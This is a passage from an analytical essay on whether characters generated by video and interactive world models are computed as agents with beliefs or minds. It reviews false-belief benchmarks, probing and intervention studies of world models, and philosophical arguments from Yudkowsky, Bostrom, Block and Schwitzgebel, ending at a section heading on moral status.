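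It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because a clip with the right people, clear gestures and a stable picture could in principle score 60 percent even if the boy never moves. Peng and colleagues also compared the automatic judge with human raters on 160 clips. The humans were more lenient about the picture and the cues, but stricter about whether the experiment's social behaviour occurred and made sense. Those last questions matter most here, and the automatic scores on them are probably too high.

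SVBench's main test contains no experiment on false beliefs. Peng and colleagues left out the seventh dimension, reasoning about mental states, because they judged all five of its experiments, including the Sally–Anne test, too long for short clips. The main results therefore can't support their conclusion that even the strongest models fail systematically at "belief-based inference".

The nearest substitute is the single experiment in the strategy column, where a helper must consider what another person can see. Sora 2 Pro got a yes on 38 of 45 questions and Veo on 24, and no other generator got more than 19. One would expect such a gap if tracking what another person can see were difficult, but the result rests on nine prompts per generator.

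When Peng and colleagues removed gazes and gestures that hint at the right response from the prompts, Hailuo and Kling did worse, as expected, but Sora 2 Pro and Veo did better. Sora 2 Pro's score rose from 73.8 percent on the easy prompts to 79.4 percent on the hard ones, which had fewer cues. Peng and colleagues attribute this to stronger social reasoning, but they add that every extra cue is one more thing to fit into a short clip. The second explanation seems sufficient, since it accounts for the lower scores on the easy prompts without any reasoning about people.

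In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked factual and causal questions about what happens in generated clips and also rated the clips' general quality. On the cases about people, Kling had the highest quality rating of eleven generators, 87.2 out of 100, but scored only 32.5 on the questions. Sora 2 scored highest on the questions, with 44.7. This is far below Sora 2 Pro's 79.6 percent in SVBench, although the versions, cases and scoring all differ.

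### Tests on interactive models

All of these generators are passive, so nobody can move the keys partway through. Interactive models have been tested less on this point, and HelloWorld's benchmark (Ouyang et al.) doesn't help because the prompt describes the reaction.

*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this. In its social interaction test, a command moves one character towards others without specifying how the others should respond. They might step aside, stop or change course. GPT-5.5 checks ten frames from each clip against a checklist that covers both the approach and the reaction, and the score is the average share of items that a clip satisfies.

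Only two of the study's seven models that accept step-by-step action commands could reliably control a visible character. LingBot-World scored 60.4 and WorldPlay 51.4. The seven text-driven generators scored between 66.4 and 85.1, with Veo 3.1 the highest. In typical failures, bystanders don't react, or the moving character walks through them. A clip earns some credit for the approach alone, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of bystanders reacted.

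One possible reason for the gap is that most world models treat other agents as part of the scenery, as *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) observes. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the interactive models. The text-driven generators also received a written description of the scene, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial systems improve the prompt before generating. The judge was also least reliable on this test, where its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.70, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 on the three other checklist tests.

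WorldExam measures reactions, such as stepping aside. To step aside, a bystander needs only the positions and speeds of two bodies, which are visible on camera, and a rule as simple as the one a DOOM monster follows.

No one seems to have published a false-belief test for an interactive model, although these models suit such a test better than passive ones. A test could use the station inspector again. In two runs from the same frame, the user moves a suitcase along the platform to the same new spot. The inspector is facing the suitcase in one run, and in the other the user first gets him to turn his back. In both runs, the user then types that the inspector goes to fetch the suitcase, without mentioning a place or what he believes. Each run could fit into Genie 3's one-minute memory.

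Suppose that over many repetitions he goes to the new spot when he was facing the suitcase and to the old one when he wasn't. Something in the system would then have tracked what was in front of him separately from what was in front of the camera, though this would not prove that he has a mind. A stated belief could not explain his behaviour here, whereas it could in MindWorldBench.

If he walks straight to the new spot in both cases, he shows omniscient bias, which is evidence against the model computing a belief for him in this situation. The model might still compute one in a simpler scene or with a clearer view of his face. If he wanders off or picks up a different suitcase, the result says almost nothing about beliefs, because the model may have lost track of the object. Control runs in which nobody moves the suitcase would show how often that happens.

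In Genie 4, even a consistent pass could come from Gemini rather than from the part of the system that generates the inspector.

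## What has been found inside these models?

Behavioural tests do not settle whether the people in these models are computed as agents or only as appearances, but researchers with access to a network can examine its internal activity. They have looked there for information about balls, paddles, board positions and falling bodies, but hardly at all for information about what a character believes or wants.

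### Reading a position and changing it

Suppose a world model generates Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network's activity at any moment consists of a great many numbers. For simplicity, suppose there are three:

*h* = (0.5, 2.0, −1.0)

An experimenter collects thousands of these lists, notes where the ball was each time, and fits a weighted sum that gives the position from the numbers. This is a linear probe. It might turn out to be

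ball position = 40 · *h*₁ + 10 · *h*₂ + 20

which gives 60 pixels here. If the formula also works on new frames, the activity contains the ball's position in a form that is easy to read. But the network itself may never read it. The single-network version of StatePlay, for example, computed a fighter's health correctly and then often generated a picture that didn't match.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the number the probe gives. The experimenter raises *h*₁ from 0.5 to 1.0, so that the probe gives 80 pixels, and lets the network continue. If the ball appears near 80 in the next frame, the network was using that part of its activity to place the ball. If the ball stays near 60, the probe was reading something that the network doesn't use to place the ball. The ball has to move to the predicted position to count as evidence, because almost any disturbance of the activity might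 change the picture somehow.

### Breakout and Pong

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (March 2026), Zhang applied both methods to DIAMOND and IRIS, two world models for Atari games. DIAMOND is the diffusion model whose agent did so well at Boxing. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a small transformer. Zhang recorded the activity of both networks on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory.

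The table gives the best linear probe's score for each quantity in Breakout. The score, R², is 1 if the probe is always right, 0 if it does only as well as always guessing the average, and negative if it does worse.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Player's paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
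| Game score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ball result is the most informative because a linear probe can't find the ball in the raw pixels. Both networks must therefore have converted the picture into a form that makes the ball's position easier to read. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are much weaker evidence, since a probe can read both from the pixels alone.

Most of IRIS's result for the ball comes from the part that turns frames into tokens, which scores 0.83 for horizontal position. The transformer that predicts the future adds only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the ball is easiest to read at the narrowest point of the network, where the picture is most compressed. Both models did better in Pong, which has a simpler picture, and linear probes recovered the ball's position there with scores of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

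Zhang reports interventions only for IRIS playing Breakout. Zhang pushed the activity in one layer along a direction the probe had found, by increasing amounts, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next tokens changed. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was about 0.97. Pushes along the paddle's direction had roughly 16 times as much effect as equally large pushes along the ball's.

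Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, which may well be right, but the test is weaker than the one in the example above. It measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the position represented by the edited activity. A larger edit in any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the study reports no comparison with random directions.

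The attention analysis also covered IRIS, which has 40 attention heads, the components that determine which tokens the network draws on. Each head concentrated on the equivalent of about three to six tokens, and the four most selective heads favoured different regions of the picture. Zhang takes this as a sign that the heads divide the work of tracking the game. Zhang also replaced the tokens one at a time to see which mattered most. In Breakout, replacing the most important token, which covered the score and part of the bricks, changed about half of the predicted tokens.

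Pong, unlike Breakout, has an opponent. Zhang also trained probes for the height of the opponent's paddle, and plots the result without giving a number. The probes presumably found it, since the player's paddle was easy to read in Breakout. But the paddle's height is a fact about a body, like the position of a luggage trolley. A policy would be a rule for moving the paddle, such as "move up when the ball is above the paddle". A goal would be even harder to establish, because the opponent would have to reach the same result in different ways.

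An experimenter could test for the rule by shifting the network's representation of the ball upwards and checking whether the opponent's paddle moves to match the false position. If it did, the network would be computing the opponent's move from the ball's position, which is roughly what a DOOM monster's program does. Zhang did not run this test.

### The Othello board

The clearest case of a network inferring something hidden comes from a language model. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any line of the opponent's discs they trap, changing those discs to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations*, the 2022 paper that introduced Othello-GPT, trained a network only on lists of moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its predicted moves were nearly always legal.

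*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses this network as an example of one that has learned an internal model of its subject. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, and the board depends on every move so far. A small nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the squares from the network's activity with an error rate of about 2 percent. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself. The network also predicted legal moves when researchers left large parts of the game out of its training, which makes memorization unlikely.

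The intervention is more convincing than the probe. The researchers altered the network's internal activity until the probe gave a different board, such as one with a single disc changed, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions then shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

The 2023 paper *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that linear probes could read the Othello board when they tested whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. Earlier linear probes had seemed to fail because they tested whether the disc was black or white. A search for beliefs in a video model could run into the same problem. A probe for "the inspector believes the suitcase is by the stairs" might fail because the network represents the belief in some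 other way, such as whether the inspector's information about the suitcase is up to date.

Like the board in Othello-GPT, a character's belief isn't shown directly in the data but can be inferred from earlier events. But Othello-GPT needed the board for nearly every prediction, so training strongly rewarded tracking it. A false belief affects a video only when the character acts on it, so a video model probably gains much less from tracking one. Freeborn also argues that networks usually learn a patchwork of rules that each work in limited situations, rather than one general model. If so, a video model could track false beliefs about keys in boxes but not about suitcases on platforms.

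### When a good probe score misleads

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) gives a reason not to infer too much from a model's success at a task. The study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three very simple tasks, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. All three models predict latents, and the study did not include video generators. In the test, each model predicts its latents several steps ahead without seeing new frames. The study then compares these predictions with the latents the model computes from the frames that actually followed. A perfect match scores 100 percent.

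One version of TD-MPC2, given a single frame at a time plus the true speeds at the start, earned a reward of 865 on the pole task, close to the 878 of a version given the full physical state. Yet the first version's predictions 30 steps ahead scored only 5 percent. LeWM's predictions from pixels, by contrast, scored 96.7 percent at ten steps, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it had the physical state. So an agent can do well without an accurate model of its world, and can do poorly with a model that predicts quite well for a short time.

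Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained nonlinear probes to read positions and speeds from the models. The errors for positions were mostly 0 to 7 percent of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers, compared with 3 to 22 percent for speeds. A single frame shows where something is but not how fast it is moving, so the network has to compute speed from several frames. When the researchers gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM only one frame, the error for speeds rose to about 130 percent. A single frame shows even less about what a character believes than about how fast a pole is swinging.

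Probes can also miss a failure. In a simulated example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept a system's record of the current state perfect but added errors to its predictions of the next state. The probes still scored 1, but the reward fell. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for four trained models on a block-pushing task. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent.

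Another difficulty is deciding what to compare a probe's results with. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested whether video generators contain information about physics that their finished videos don't show. Probes of the activity in the generator WAN-1.3B correctly distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones 81 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for V-JEPA 2, a network made for analyzing video. The study argues that the generator constructs this information itself, because a linear probe found none in the compressed video that the generator started from.

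Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this interpretation. In November 2026 he reported that the information was in the compressed video after all. A linear probe finds it once somebody computes how much each region changes from frame to frame. With that one extra step, a probe on the compressed video picked out the possible clip in about 80 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. (Ghorbani accepts that the generator might still add something, since his probe got only 62 percent when it had to judge clips one at a time.)

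Most of Ghorbani's study concerns simpler generators, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a moving skeleton. At each denoising step, these models produce an estimate of the finished movement. A fifth of the way through, a linear probe trained on the internal activity predicted the final movement's balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for a simple formula applied to the estimate. When Ghorbani tuned flexible probes for both, the estimate scored 0.89 and the activity 0.86, and combining them did not improve the prediction. The activity's higher score in the first comparison is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge, since only the activity had a trained probe.

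To check that his method could detect hidden information, Ghorbani then planted a weak signal in the activity, and the method found it. The method also found one real exception early in the process, when one model's activity predicted how fast a jumping body would fall better than the estimate did, with the combined R² rising from 0.35 to 0.43. The advantage had nearly disappeared by 60 percent of the way through, and it was small and unstable in a second model. He did not test whether the models use any of this information.

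One of his corrections concerns a probe for gravity that at first seemed to do very well. Most of the bodies in the air in that data were floating, a common error in these models, and the probe was mainly distinguishing floating bodies from falling ones. A probe for a character's goal could go wrong in the same way, by detecting which way the character is facing.

### Has anyone looked for a goal or a belief?

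No published study seems to have decoded a character's goal, belief or emotion inside a video generator or interactive world model, and probably none has decoded a character's gaze. Some studies come close in some respects.

*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) measured where activity is strongest inside the video generator Wan2.2. The first layers respond mainly to the background and layout. From about the tenth layer on, activity concentrates on the objects that matter for the task and varies with how they move and interact. A network that treats the important things in a scene separately has a place where it could represent a person, but the measurements don't show what it computes there.

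*EmoWorld* (Wang, Zhyldyzbekov and colleagues, 2026) studies emotion as a quality of the scene, such as an ominous street, rather than as a state of the people in it. It compares a generator's internal activity for neutral panoramas with its activity for emotional versions of the same places. The differences gave a direction for each of 27 emotions, and adding one of these directions to the activity mainly changed the light, colours and contrast.

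*Video-Only ToM* (2026) trained probes for goals, beliefs and actions, but in models that answer questions about videos. Those models don't have to generate what a person on screen does next. MindWorldBench tests video generators. Li and colleagues assume that a generator has to infer the character's intention while producing the video, but they score only the finished video.

The closest thing to an experiment on a character's beliefs uses simulated pedestrians who are never drawn. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that predicts which of 24 places a pedestrian is walking to. The network first uses earlier walks to estimate what kinds of places the pedestrian likes and which places they believe are open. It then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. During training, the researchers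 gave the network the pedestrians' actual preferences and beliefs.

Because the network keeps the two estimates separate, the researchers could change either one without changing anything else. Giving a pedestrian a different preference, such as food instead of a class, raised the probability of destinations of that kind by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Changing a pedestrian's beliefs to mark their destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who weren't in the training data.

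A version of the network with no belief estimate also predicted destinations almost as well, within about one percentage point of the full version. This is partly because pedestrians believed that at most 5 of the 24 places were closed, so false beliefs seldom mattered. Doering and colleagues found that the network identified false beliefs better when they were more common. False beliefs probably seldom matter in ordinary video either. If a network with a built-in place for beliefs and the correct answers in training makes so little use of beliefs, a video generator that has neither may not learn to compute them at all.

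### Changing the inspector's mind

A direct test would be to find a character's false belief inside a video model, change it, and check whether only that character behaves differently. In the railway station from the earlier example, an inspector and a porter could both want to fetch a suitcase that somebody moves from a bench to the stairs. In some runs the inspector has his back turned during the move, in others the porter does, and in others both or neither. The experimenter also needs runs in which the suitcase moves from the stairs to the bench, so that a probe can't predict the inspector's belief from the suitcase's location or the porter's belief.

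The first step is to train a probe on the network's activity just before either man sets off, to predict where the inspector last saw the suitcase. The probe must then work on new stations with new faces. For comparison, an equally flexible probe should receive only the past frames, as in Ghorbani's study, because those frames show who had his back turned and a capable probe could infer the inspector's belief from them alone.

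The second step is the edit. Take a run in which both men watched the move, so both should go to the stairs. The experimenter changes the inspector's belief to "bench", leaves the picture and the starting noise as they were, and lets the model continue. Over many runs, the effect on each man is

effect = *p*(he goes to the bench, with the edit) − *p*(he goes to the bench, without it)

This should be large for the inspector and close to zero for the porter.

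| What happens after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the inspector goes to the bench, and the suitcase stays by the stairs | The edit changed something that works as his belief |
| The suitcase appears by the bench | The edit changed the model's record of the suitcase |
| Both men go to the bench | The men share one representation of where the suitcase is |
| Nothing changes | The network doesn't use what the probe read |
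| The picture falls apart | The edit damaged the activity |

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a model that predicts the movements of two colliding discs and summarizes the situation in 192 numbers. They changed one disc's speed with a single edit to those numbers, restricted to four directions in the space the numbers define, and the model then continued on its own for 12 steps. In two of three newly trained copies, the results met all the criteria they had fixed in advance. Random edits of the same size, edits aimed at the wrong disc, and edits made at the wrong time did not produce the intended future. An edit meant to change a disc's position instead of its speed failed these comparisons.

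The station experiment would need the same controls, with an edit to the porter's belief in place of the wrong disc. It would also have to rule out that the experimenter had found a direction for "walk to the bench" rather than a belief. One way is to change the inspector's goal by telling him that the suitcase is dangerous and he must stay away from it. He should then avoid the bench if the edit makes him believe the suitcase is there, but still go to the bench if the edit only makes him walk there.

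The edit also might not last. Liu and Chen's model passes its 192 numbers from one step to the next, so a single change can last. GameNGen would compute the true belief again for the next frame, because its past frames would still show the inspector watching the suitcase move. The experimenter would have to repeat the edit for every frame until the inspector set off. In a model that stores its activity for earlier frames, it might be enough to edit the stored activity from the moment the inspector saw the suitcase move.

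## Does predicting people well require computing minds?

Nobody has yet found a character's belief or goal inside a video model. But there is an argument that any model that gets good enough at predicting people is likely to develop something like a mind, even if nobody designed it to.

### From good predictions to people

The argument goes like this:

1. What people do depends on what they believe, want and feel.
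2. A model that works out these mental states can therefore predict people better than a model that doesn't.
3. A search for the most accurate model will tend to find one that works them out, in more and more detail.
4. A sufficiently detailed model of a person's mental states is itself a person.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the most accurate model of a human to be a detailed simulation, based on an analogy with astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions using circles upon circles that didn't look much like the solar system. Later models simulated each planet's motion from moment to moment, and were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

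Yudkowsky argues that an accurate model of his mind could itself have a mind, even though a model of Neptune has no gravity, because it must also predict what he says about his own experience. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reason he does. He thinks it likely, though not certain, that a powerful enough AI would automatically create models that are themselves people.

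Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a website about AI alignment, calls this the "problem of sapient models". It is the best-known route to mind crime. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes Bostrom's idea that an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them through whatever scenarios it wanted to test, and then discard them. The number of simulated people could be very large, because an AI might consider many versions of each person. Arbital adds that a model doesn't have to be the same person as its subject to matter morally. A model of the station inspector that got his childhood completely wrong would still matter if the model were a person.

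### Two ways to reach 66 percent

The step from better prediction to mental states is less secure than it looks. A video model can learn about a character's mind only from the past frames and whatever text it receives. Working out his mental state gives it no new information. It is one way of using the information it already has:

*p*(action | past) = Σ *p*(mental state | past) · *p*(action | mental state, past)

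Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the inspector believes the suitcase is on the bench and a 30 percent chance that he believes it is by the stairs. Ninety percent of the time he goes where he believes it is, and otherwise he goes to the other place. The chance that he goes to the bench is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A network that reached the same 66 percent probability from a rule of thumb about men with their backs turned would do as well in training as one that computed his beliefs.

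Computing mental states helps a model predict people when there are too many different situations for rules of thumb to cover. The benefit therefore depends on what the model has to predict. Tracking the hidden board was useful for Othello-GPT, while tracking beliefs helped the network for simulated pedestrians only a little.

A figure such as 66 percent also isn't a man with a belief. According to Arbital, an efficient model might handle a range of possibilities without computing one exact human, but the computation could still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. Yudkowsky also doubts that a model is safe because parts of it are abstract. He replies that this would be convenient if it were true, but asks how anybody would know.

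A forecast can give an inspector a two-thirds chance of walking to the bench, but a video generator has to show him either going there or not, and the later frames have to follow from that. So a generated character becomes more definite as the run goes on. But the network only has to determine what is visible, so it can show the inspector walking to the bench without determining whether he likes his job.

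### A test for what is not a person

Nobody knows exactly which computations are people, so Yudkowsky proposed looking for a more modest test, which he called a nonperson predicate. In Arbital's version, the test examines a program and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person.

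A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless, so the test also has to clear some of the complicated programs people want to run, such as one that generates a crowded station. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no nontrivial test to offer.

The original DOOM is an easy case. A programmer can read everything the game stores about a monster and every rule that moves it, and hardly anyone would hesitate to conclude that it has no mind. GameNGen draws the same monsters with a network that nobody can read line by line. It retains only about three seconds of play, but a short memory isn't enough to rule out a mind, because some people with severe amnesia lose new experiences almost as quickly and are still people.

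A better test would use a property that every person must have. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes agency, theory of mind (the ability to reason about other minds) and self-awareness. If all three are necessary, a program that lacks any one of them isn't a person. But Ward finds the evidence on whether language models have them surprisingly inconclusive, and much less is known about video models.

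Arbital also notes that if the test rules out certain models of people, the next most accurate model an AI could use may be a person that the test doesn't recognize. A reader of the article pointed out that the test can't involve running a program to see how it behaves, because if the program is a person, running it would create that person.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by having a short, readable program choose what each character does and using the video model only to draw it. The way choices are made would then be easy to check, but developers would still need to check whether the video model computes minds when it draws the characters. Arbital lists a related idea, which is to restrict an AI to a narrow class of agent models that people are fairly sure aren't sentient.

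### Bostrom's shadow-people

Bostrom had earlier described simulated people who might need no minds. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the possibility that a future civilization fully simulates only one person or a small group. The rest would be "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious.

The passengers at the back of the platform fit this description well, with the user as the person who mustn't notice. Bostrom's simulators also fill in details only when somebody is about to look, much as many world models generate a street only when the camera turns towards it. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory of it. Google DeepMind can't hide mistakes from its users this way, but they know the world is generated and tolerate many mistakes.

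One of Bostrom's two doubts about shadow-people is that it isn't clear how much less computation they would need than real people. A passenger who crosses the platform and disappears would surely need far less. But a shadow-person who is somebody's wife for forty years would have to remember the wedding, change her mind about things and explain why, and the simulators might end up computing most of what they had hoped to leave out.

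He also doubts whether anything could behave indistinguishably from a real human and have no experience. Twenty years later, Bostrom and Shulman still leave this question open in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They suggest that systems that mimic suffering without being conscious might be acceptable in entertainment, but add "if possible".

Bostrom's simulations also divide their computation in the opposite way to a video model. He estimates that simulating a human brain takes very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and he treats the computation needed to simulate what it sees and hears as negligible by comparison. A video model is built to produce what somebody sees, so it would compute minds only if that improved the picture. Bostrom's case for simulated minds also depends on copying the brain's own processes in fine detail, perhaps down to single synapses.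 He says he doesn't need to assume that humanlike behaviour would be enough to create a mind.

### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that humanlike behaviour isn't even enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. They might base its replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

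When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

He extends the idea to a robot with eyes like film cameras. There are only finitely many pictures of a given sharpness, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each sequence. They could do the same for the people in a generated world. A table of stored videos, one for every sequence of keys the user might press, could produce a perfectly convincing inspector.

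Block estimated that his conversation table would hold about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. A table for a world model would also be impractically large. In the first Genie, the user picks one of eight codes ten times a second, which allows 8⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², different one-minute sequences of choices from a single starting picture. No network could store a video for each sequence, so the model has to rely on general patterns.

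Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, which is enough for his conclusion that behaviour alone can't prove there is a mind behind it. But that possibility tells us little about what a real network does. A network could save an enormous amount of space by using general patterns, either in how people look when they move or in how they decide.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that language models are much closer to lookup tables than brains are, and that consciousness depends on continual learning, which released models lack because their weights no longer change. GameNGen's weights don't change during play either, so the argument would also count against its monsters being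 conscious.

Another of Block's examples more directly challenges the idea that a detailed enough model of a person is a person. A robot contains a complete description of someone's psychology. When somebody asks the robot a question, a computer uses the description to deduce what the person described would think and say, and the robot says it. Block finds it far from obvious that the robot thinks those thoughts itself, since it only manipulates descriptions of them. He admits that this argument is incomplete. Bostrom and Shulman reject his view and maintain that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

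Block explains in a footnote that some systems of this kind could be intelligent, but that the robot isn't because its internal states don't affect one another the way a person's mental states do. The station experiment could be used to check for a similar interaction in a video model, since its dangerous suitcase condition tests whether the inspector's belief and goal work together.

### Where the table came from

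Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) accepts that Block's giant lookup table (GLUT) isn't conscious, but asks how it came to exist. (GAZP stands for Yudkowsky's "generalized anti-zombie principle".) A table that reproduces a human's behaviour is extremely improbable, so something must have selected its entries. The obvious way to fill it in would be to compute how a human brain responds to every possible input, which would involve simulating a vast number of people. Like a mobile phone, the finished table would then talk about consciousness because there is, or was, somebody at the other end. Only a table produced by pure chance would have nobody behind it, and Yudkowsky doesn't think that table would be conscious either.

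He applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that remixes human writing. The chatbot might not be conscious, but the people who wrote the text were. With video, the conscious source is usually the people who were filmed. When a generated basketball player misses and runs after the ball, his movements come from players who were trying to score.

A generated character's behavior doesn't always originate in the mind that a viewer imagines. A generated man may look terrified because the model was trained on footage of an actor who was thinking about something else while playing a character that a screenwriter had decided should be afraid. The behavior of GameNGen's monsters comes from a few rules that programmers wrote into a game.

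But unlike a phone, which only passes on what somebody says, a world model can produce a move that nobody recorded, like Margit's tail swing in the Elden Ring model. The more a character's response depends on combining circumstances that never occurred together in the recordings, the more of that response the network must have computed itself. The characters resemble us because their behaviour derives from real people, but that doesn't rule out a mind in the network, since children also learn much of their behaviour from other people.

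### Why a flinch is weak evidence of fear

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion from a similar starting point. Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush and sound like rattlesnakes. The sound is a sign of venom in a rattlesnake, but gopher snakes make it because other animals react to the resemblance, so somebody who knows this can't infer venom from the sound.

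A person who says "hello" usually means to greet somebody, but a toy says it because its designers copied the sound for children who would recognize it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are largely mimics like the toy, because their basic training rewards only similarity to human text. We therefore can't infer that a model is conscious from behaviour that would be good evidence of consciousness in a person. Schwitzgebel and Pober would give an alien who behaved just as well the benefit of the doubt about consciousness, because nothing suggests that the alien evolved to resemble us.

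The same reasoning applies to video. A real person's flinch from a falling suitcase is evidence of fear, but a generated passenger flinches mainly because people in the training footage did. If everyone in the footage had smiled at falling suitcases, the passenger would smile. So we can learn very little from the flinch about whether the model computes fear.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition of mimicry requires a receiver who takes the copied feature as a sign of something. Genie 4's talking characters, made for human users, seem to meet it. A zombie in Dreamer 4's practice runs may not, because the agent trains on latents and nobody has to be impressed by a picture. The zombie resembles real Minecraft zombies because accurate predictions are useful for training. That hardly makes its behaviour better evidence of a mind, though, since the resemblance still comes from fitting recordings.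 (Language models are also less purely mimics after further training for correct answers or success at tasks, so the argument may be somewhat weaker for a character whose actions Gemini plans.)

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic passes every test of interaction that a human passes, anyone who denies that it is conscious must be relying on something other than the evidence. Schwitzgebel and Pober would reply that how a system came to behave as it does is part of the evidence. Their reply seems right, and the generated characters of 2026 are far from perfect mimics anyway.

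The mimicry argument doesn't show that a mimic has no mind. A butterfly might copy a poisonous species' wing pattern by producing the poison, if that were the easiest way to get the colours. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) similarly allows that an AI might mimic people using mechanisms equivalent to those in the human brain. Whether computing fear is the easiest way to produce a convincing flinch depends on how convincing the flinch has to be.

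### What the present worlds demand

Today's interactive video worlds don't require a model to predict people in much depth. Suppose a passer-by is in view for ten seconds and in each second can walk on, stop, turn or step aside. That allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, courses of action, and most of the likely ones look natural. If he stops, nobody will find out why. A long conversation would require more, because someone who talks for five hours at 150 words a minute says 45,000 words, and a listener can ask how any of them fit together.

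Sessions last only a few minutes, so no character has to keep the same goal for an hour, and most never have to speak. Users also tolerate mistakes such as people walking through each other, so developers can release a model long before it predicts people very well. The argument from prediction is about the most accurate model of a human, and these models are far less accurate. Their failures in the false-belief tests are what one would expect if training had put little pressure on them to compute minds.

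Conversation is the exception because answers have to make sense. But any mind behind a Genie 4 character's answers might be in Gemini. Bostrom and Shulman describe a case that would fit, in which a digital actor's "method acting" creates a model of a character inside the actor, and that character could suffer even while the actor is comfortable.

### What would make the argument stronger

Shortcuts would be less useful in longer conversations. Block suggested that a small table combined with a few tricks might match an ordinary person for a while, especially since people get bored and stop listening. His model for the tricks was Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program from the 1960s, which picked out words like "father" and turned them into questions. But such a machine has to store more as the test gets longer, and eventually no amount of ingenuity is enough. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly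 argue that the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They think sufficiently demanding mimicry could also require a representation of oneself and an understanding of language.

Language models already hold conversations that last for hours, and people still disagree about whether there are minds behind them. So a longer interaction with a character would strengthen the case that the character's beliefs and goals are somewhere in the system, but it wouldn't show that the character is a person.

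Lasting memory would help too, but the kind matters. A developer could save the line "the user was rude on Tuesday" in a text file and have a language model read it before the inspector's next conversation. The inspector would then know about the insult from notes. It would matter more if the insult changed how he treated other passengers, what he noticed about the user and how readily he forgave the next offence, without anyone having written those effects down.

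Predicting particular individuals would probably put the most pressure on a model to compute minds. A generated shopkeeper looks natural whether she accepts a late return or refuses it, but a prediction about an actual shopkeeper can be wrong. If developers scored a model on thousands of her later decisions, including some in situations unlike any in her recordings, it would do better if it inferred what she cares about and whom she trusts. This is close to the case Yudkowsky had in mind. Even so, much of what people do is habit, and a record of her past refusals might predict most of the new ones without any model of her reasons.

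Stricter judges would add to the pressure. Schwitzgebel and Pober compare deceptive mimicry to an arms race, in which the mimic improves as its audience gets better at spotting fakes. Suppose a company offered people simulated visits with a dead grandmother. A granddaughter who had known her for thirty years would notice mistakes that a stranger would miss. But if she asked what her grandmother would have thought of her new husband, there would be no true answer to compare with the model's, so training could reward the model only for an answer that the granddaughter believed.

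## If a character were computed as an agent, would it matter morally?

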